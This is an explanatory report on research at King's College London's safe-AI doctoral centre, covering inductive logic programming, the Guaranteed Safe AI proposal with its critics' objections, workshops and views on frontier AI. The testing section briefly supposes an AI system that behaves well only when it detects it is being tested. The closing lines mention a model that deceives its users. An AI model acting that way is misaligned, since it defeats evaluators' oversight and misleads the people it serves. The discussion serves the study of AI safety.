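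Speed matters most for results about particular models. The language model scores in Turbulence were out of date within a couple of years, while Ward's definition of intention is as applicable to a new model as it was to GPT-4. A field with only short projects would produce many measurements but might lack the concepts to interpret them, and researchers who did only long projects could spend years on systems that nobody uses any more.

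Mentors from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind give MATS fellows contact with people who build the most capable systems, which is hard for a university to match. It also means that AI company employees choose many of the questions that new researchers work on. The centre's industrial partners are companies such as BT and Royal Mail, which mostly use AI rather than build frontier models.

### How safe symbolic learning is

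The centre's stated core focus depends on the idea that symbolic methods are safer than neural ones. Nandi Schoots, then a student there, examined this idea with Gavin Leech and Joar Skalse in *Safety Properties of Inductive Logic Programming* (2021). Inductive logic programming (ILP) learns logical rules that generalise from training examples and background knowledge (Cropper, Dumančić and colleagues, *Inductive logic programming at 30*, 2021).

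For example, suppose that a hospital has records of rooms that a cleaning robot should and should not have entered. From these, an ILP program might learn the rule:

enter a room if it is dirty and empty.

The hospital also wants the robot never to enter a room where someone is asleep. To prove that it never will, a program assumes that the robot has entered such a room and looks for a contradiction. The robot enters only when its rule applies, so the room must be empty. But the background knowledge includes the fact that a room with someone asleep in it is not empty. This contradiction proves that the robot can never break the requirement.

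If the robot had learned only "enter a room if it is dirty", the proof would fail, and a dirty room with a sleeping patient would be the counterexample. An engineer could fix the rule by adding "and empty". Fixing a neural network usually means retraining it, which gives the engineer much less control over what else changes.

Schoots and her co-authors found that ILP has many of the properties that make a system safer, at least in the areas where it works well. Users can state requirements in advance as part of the background knowledge, and they can read, check and edit the result. Checking can be very hard in the worst case for both logic programs and neural networks, but it is often easy for the rules that ILP produces. There was less evidence on readability. In one earlier study of 16 people, having the rules helped participants apply a concept they could not work out themselves, though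 complicated rules helped less.

ILP did less well on robustness. Renaming the terms in the examples or repeating an example doesn't change what it learns, but changing the label on one example can change the rules completely. If someone recorded by mistake that the robot was right to enter a dirty room with a patient in it, "dirty and empty" would no longer fit the data, and the program might learn "dirty" instead. Some ILP systems tolerate such errors by allowing exceptions, but they may then also allow exceptions to a safety requirement expressed through examples.

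A more basic limitation is that ILP needs data already in symbolic form. If a robot uses a neural network to detect from camera images whether a room is empty, the proof holds only when the network is right. Schoots and her co-authors also doubted hybrids, which they thought tended to lose ILP's safety advantages. They noted that about 130 researchers worldwide worked on ILP, compared with 13,000 people at a single machine learning conference, so its poor performance on most tasks may partly reflect a lack of investment. More investment would still not make it easy to write logical rules for recognising a face.

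The paper therefore supports a weaker version of the centre's claim, that symbolic learning is safer on tasks it can handle. The 2021 paper by STAI CDT's Nandi Schoots on the safety properties of inductive logic programming (ILP) also reports a proposal to write specifications with ILP. People would label examples of safe and unsafe behaviour, ILP would turn them into readable rules, and other people would check the rules before a neural network had to follow them. This would help with requirements that people can recognise but cannot easily state. Researchers are still using ILP to make learned behaviour readable, as in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026).

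### Guaranteed Safe AI

Skalse was later joint first author of a much more ambitious proposal with David Dalrymple of ARIA, the government funder whose Safeguarded AI programme pursues a similar approach. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) argues that developers of highly capable or safety-critical AI should have to supply a quantitative guarantee of its safety. The paper's co-authors include Joseph Halpern, whose definition of intention Ward and MacDermott revised.

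They consider testing insufficient because testers can miss serious failures. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. Tests also depend on conditions staying the same. A self-driving car's record of a million safe miles will be a poor guide if other drivers start to behave more aggressively around it. A system that can tell when it is being tested is even harder to assess, because it might behave well only during tests.

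A guarantee in their sense has three components. A delivery robot on a pavement can illustrate them:

- The **world model** describes how the robot affects its surroundings. Suppose the robot travels at 2 metres a second and takes one second to stop, covering 1 metre as it does so. Pedestrians may move in any direction at up to 3 metres a second.
- The **safety specification** states which outcomes are acceptable. Here, the robot must have stopped before it touches anyone.
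- The **verifier** proves that the robot meets the specification in the world model. While the robot is stopping, it covers 1 metre and a pedestrian covers at most 3. If it always brakes when someone is still more than 4 metres away, it will stop in time.

This world model allows every path someone could walk within the speed limit, rather than predicting which one they will take, and the proof covers all of them. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour this way because a human-readable model would probably not predict it accurately.

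The robot's controller can be a neural network that nobody understands, because the verifier only has to check each action the network outputs and can block any that might break the specification. The proposal therefore does not depend on proofs about a large network's internals, which today's verifiers cannot produce.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0, which means no model, to level 5, where no model is necessary because the specification holds in every possible world. The model that Goodall and Belardinelli's game-playing agents learned would be at level 1, which covers trained simulators that people cannot inspect. At level 3, experts have checked the whole model, and at level 4, it follows provably from the laws of physics. Specifications have a similar scale, from no specification at level 0 to a complete account of what humans want at level 7. The robot's requirement,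 a handwritten rule about one limited property, is at about level 3.

They also give a formula for the effect of errors in the world model. Suppose a proof shows that a system is safe for n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The probability that the system is safe in the real world is then at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is 1 in 1,000, the formula guarantees a 97 per cent probability of safety over 30 steps but only 37 per cent over 1,000. A robot that makes ten decisions a second takes 1,000 steps in under two minutes. To guarantee 99 per cent over 1,000 steps, ε would have to be about 1 in 100,000. The true probability of safety may be much higher than the formula gives, because most errors in the model won't cause an accident. But someone still has to justify the value of ε with evidence about the world, which a proof can't provide.

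### Objections about modelling the world

This is the main objection of the proposal's critics. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson gives the example of the computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers used formal verification to show that its software would not fail because of internal bugs. Their proof did not cover the landing itself, which also depended on hardware and conditions on Mars. About half of Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an estimate that software causes about a fifth of the risk of failure. Eliminating every software fault would then reduce the failure rate from about 50 to 40 per cent, which would be well worth doing but would not come close to guaranteeing a landing.

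Dickson expects the problem to be much worse for the threats that worry people most. He argues that scientists would have to simulate a human body for years to know whether a new virus would harm someone. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes of a single very simple cell. Scientists would also need accurate measurements of the body at the start, and in 2024 Google had mapped only about a millionth of a human brain.

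Zac Hatfield-Dodds develops a widely used program for testing software. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he says the proposal moves the problem instead of solving it, because developers now have to show that their world model matches the world. He would rather they asked directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't happen.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the proposal, answers both men mainly by arguing that a world model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model may state only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, and a proof that relies on this limit is valid for any temperature below it. Similarly, the pavement robot doesn't need a simulation of the pedestrian's brain or data about where the pedestrian is going, because it relies only on a maximum speed.

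This is a good answer for the robot, but with such a cautious model it would hardly move on a crowded pavement, where someone is nearly always within 4 metres. If its designers lowered the assumed maximum speed to let it move more, someone running for a bus could exceed it and make the model false. An electric scooter travelling at 6 metres a second already breaks the original assumption. The reply proposes a monitor that detects when events depart from the model and switches the system to a more conservative policy. This would help with errors that develop slowly, but it might detect the scooter too late.

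Chatbots have no obvious equivalent of a maximum speed. A reader could ignore a chatbot's advice, misunderstand it or post it online for millions of others. If the model allows all of these responses, hardly any useful advice is provably safe, but excluding some of them requires a theory of how people behave. Dickson makes a similar point about misinformation, where a genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context.

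The critics do overstate parts of their case. Dickson writes that advocates mostly hope to guarantee failure rates of zero, but Dalrymple and colleagues explicitly accept an upper limit on the probability of harm. A reader who commented on his essay also objected to the virus example. Proving that a DNA synthesiser will refuse to make certain known pathogens is a much narrower task than proving that any sequence is harmless. Engineers could plausibly prove that a machine checks every order against a list. To rule out harm from a pathogen that isn't on the list, they would need the biology that Dickson says is missing. Even a modest limit on the probability of harm could require much of that biology.

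Hatfield-Dodds also objects that even a small language model has far too many weights to verify. He is right about current tools, but the proposal allows a verifier to check the model's outputs instead. He adds that proofs are irrelevant if they treat a computer's rounded numbers as exact. This is too strong, since such a proof can still rule out most causes of failure.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue, among other answers, that an AI system dangerous enough to threaten humanity would have to be good at carrying out complicated plans, so accurate world models must be possible. This does not show that the kind of model they need is possible, because a verifier has to cover every action the system might take, while the system needs to predict only the results of the plan it chooses and can change that plan along the way.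 The system's knowledge may also be in a form that people cannot read.

Their better answer is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least puts them in writing. A city council can ask about scooters if the robot's designers have written down "3 metres a second", but it may not know about an assumption that is implicit in the training data.

The reply also suggests making guarantees for short periods and renewing them. In one design, an advanced controller runs the system while the verifier repeatedly checks that a simpler backup could still bring it to safety. For example, an autopilot could fly an efficient route as long as the backup could level the wings and climb from the aircraft's current position. This is similar to Goodall and Belardinelli's shield but stricter, because the shield switches to its safe policy without first simulating whether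 that policy will work. The design makes sense for aircraft and robots, but it is less useful when the harm cannot be reversed, such as after a chatbot has given out instructions for a weapon.

The two sides also disagree about how much AI will help. Dickson doubted in 2024 that AI would improve formal models much before it became dangerous. An advocate who replied to *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* expected AI systems to become far better at mathematics over the following decade. As AI systems write more of the formal proofs, the verifier becomes easier to build and run. Proofs about software benefit most, because they are about the program itself. Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software, but he does not think it can replace research on the safety of general AI systems.

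Better proofs do not show whether pedestrians stay below 3 metres a second, or whether the specification includes every kind of harm that matters. AI could also propose world models, and Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having language models write them as readable programs. People would then have to check the world models, which could take longer than writing them. Commercial practice in 2026 still fell short of the proposal, and even Safe Intelligence relied on tests to check language models.

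### Shared workshops and students

Students from the centre brought symbolic and alignment researchers together before many of them worked on language models. Schoots, Ward, Matt MacDermott, Henrik Åslund and Dylan Cope organised a workshop in London on 2 November 2022 with Rob Kirk of University College London. STAI CDT's *Safe and Trustworthy AI Workshop 2022* (2022) reports 39 posters and more than 150 attendees. Tom Everitt, Ward's co-author at DeepMind, spoke about causality in AI risk. Jesse Clifton of the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how advanced technology could cause large-scale suffering, spoke about cooperative AI.

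The centre paid for the workshop, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on catastrophic risks, paid for the prizes. According to the workshop's page, *Safe and Trustworthy AI Workshop 2022* (2022), three posters shared first prize and seven shared second, though the centre's news item mentions only five winning posters. Hana Kopecka, a student at the centre, shared first prize with Dane Sherburn and Jessica Cooper. Three more of the centre's students, Elfia Bezou-Vrakatseli, Madeleine Waller and Avinash Kori, were among the second-prize winners.

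Sherburn was then a MATS fellow with a mentor from OpenAI, where he later worked. His poster was about getting language models to criticise their own step-by-step reasoning in arithmetic. According to MATS, he tied with another of its fellows, Jessica Rumbelow. She is probably the Jessica Cooper on the workshop's list, in which case two of the three first prizes went to MATS fellows. In late 2022, students from a doctoral programme for symbolic AI and fellows from an alignment research programme were competing for the same prizes.

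Ward and Åslund organised a second workshop in July 2023 with Elizabeth Black and Francesco Belardinelli, this time at an international conference on logic programming. STAI CDT's *2023 Workshop on Safe and Trustworthy AI (STAI 23)* (2023) lists a talk on how attackers can fool large neural networks, an unusual subject for that conference. The workshop also included a discussion of the relationship between researchers in AI ethics and those concerned with catastrophic risk. The two groups often disagree about priorities, such as whether to work first on biased lending today or on loss of control over future systems.

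Richard Willis won second prize for the best presentation with a paper, written with Michael Luck, on resolving social dilemmas by having agents commit to transfer rewards. Suppose two agents get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 4. Each does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does. Now suppose each commits to giving the other a share s of its reward. An agent that exploits a cooperative partner keeps 4(1 − s), while one that cooperates still gets 3, so cooperating is better once s is more than a quarter. The same threshold applies when the partner doesn't cooperate. Clifton's talk the year before was on a similar subject.

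Students can also combine a PhD with a fellowship. In January 2025, Mason-Williams became one of 20 Talos Fellows, chosen from what he says were thousands of applicants. For three months alongside his doctorate, he studied subjects such as the governance of computing power and the politics of AI regulation, and spent a week meeting policymakers in Brussels (Mason-Williams, 2025, *Israel Mason-Williams*).

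The fellowship led him to write a paper on reproducibility, which he presented at a workshop of ICML, a leading machine learning conference. In it, he recommends that AI researchers register their plans before an experiment, use large enough samples and proper significance tests, and publish negative results. Politicians who regulate AI based on a finding that nobody can repeat may make a serious mistake. Ouyang's experiments on ChatGPT illustrate the problem well.

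The evaluation programme a year later was closer to Mason-Williams's technical research. He presented work from AgentGuard, a project with Microsoft Research, on how differences in the behaviour of large models affect their performance on reasoning tasks. He got training in policy and evaluation through the fellowships, and time to research how neural networks work through the PhD. A student who already has a studentship can try a new subject this way with little risk to their income.

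### Views of frontier risk

The AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 focused mainly on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. STAI CDT collected comments from its community, including Black, her deputy Alessandra Russo, the supervisor Sanjay Modgil and the student Lennart Wachowiak. The centre says the comments mainly covered regulation, safety and trust, and the need to hear from different disciplines and underrepresented groups. Modgil also wrote about why regulating AI requires an interdisciplinary approach. These themes are closer to the centre's training in responsible research than to its work on proofs.

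Other academics at King's, whom the college did not identify as members of the centre, disagreed about the summit. In King's College London's *King's researchers comment on the outcomes of the UK AI Safety Summit* (2023), Peta Masters worried that leading developers had an interest in exaggerating their products' abilities and dangers to keep control of future decisions. Juan Grigera criticised the exclusion of the workers and communities AI affects most. Raquel Iniesta welcomed the agreement to test advanced models before release.

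Mackenzie Jorgensen co-wrote *Frontier AI, Power, and the Public Interest* with Leslie, Ashurst and 14 others. The paper contrasts the summit's language about a turning point in history with its results, which were mostly voluntary commitments and new institutes with few powers. It argues that discussions of unexpected capabilities and testing before release left out more basic questions, such as who sets the agenda for AI, who decides how companies use it and who benefits. It proposes treating AI as "a global public utility subject to democratic control".

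Jorgensen's lending experiments raise the same questions on a smaller scale, because borrowers do not choose which fairness constraint a bank adopts. Democratic control could give them a say, but technical research would still be needed, because a public utility could also release a model that deceives its users or fails in ways nobody had tested for.
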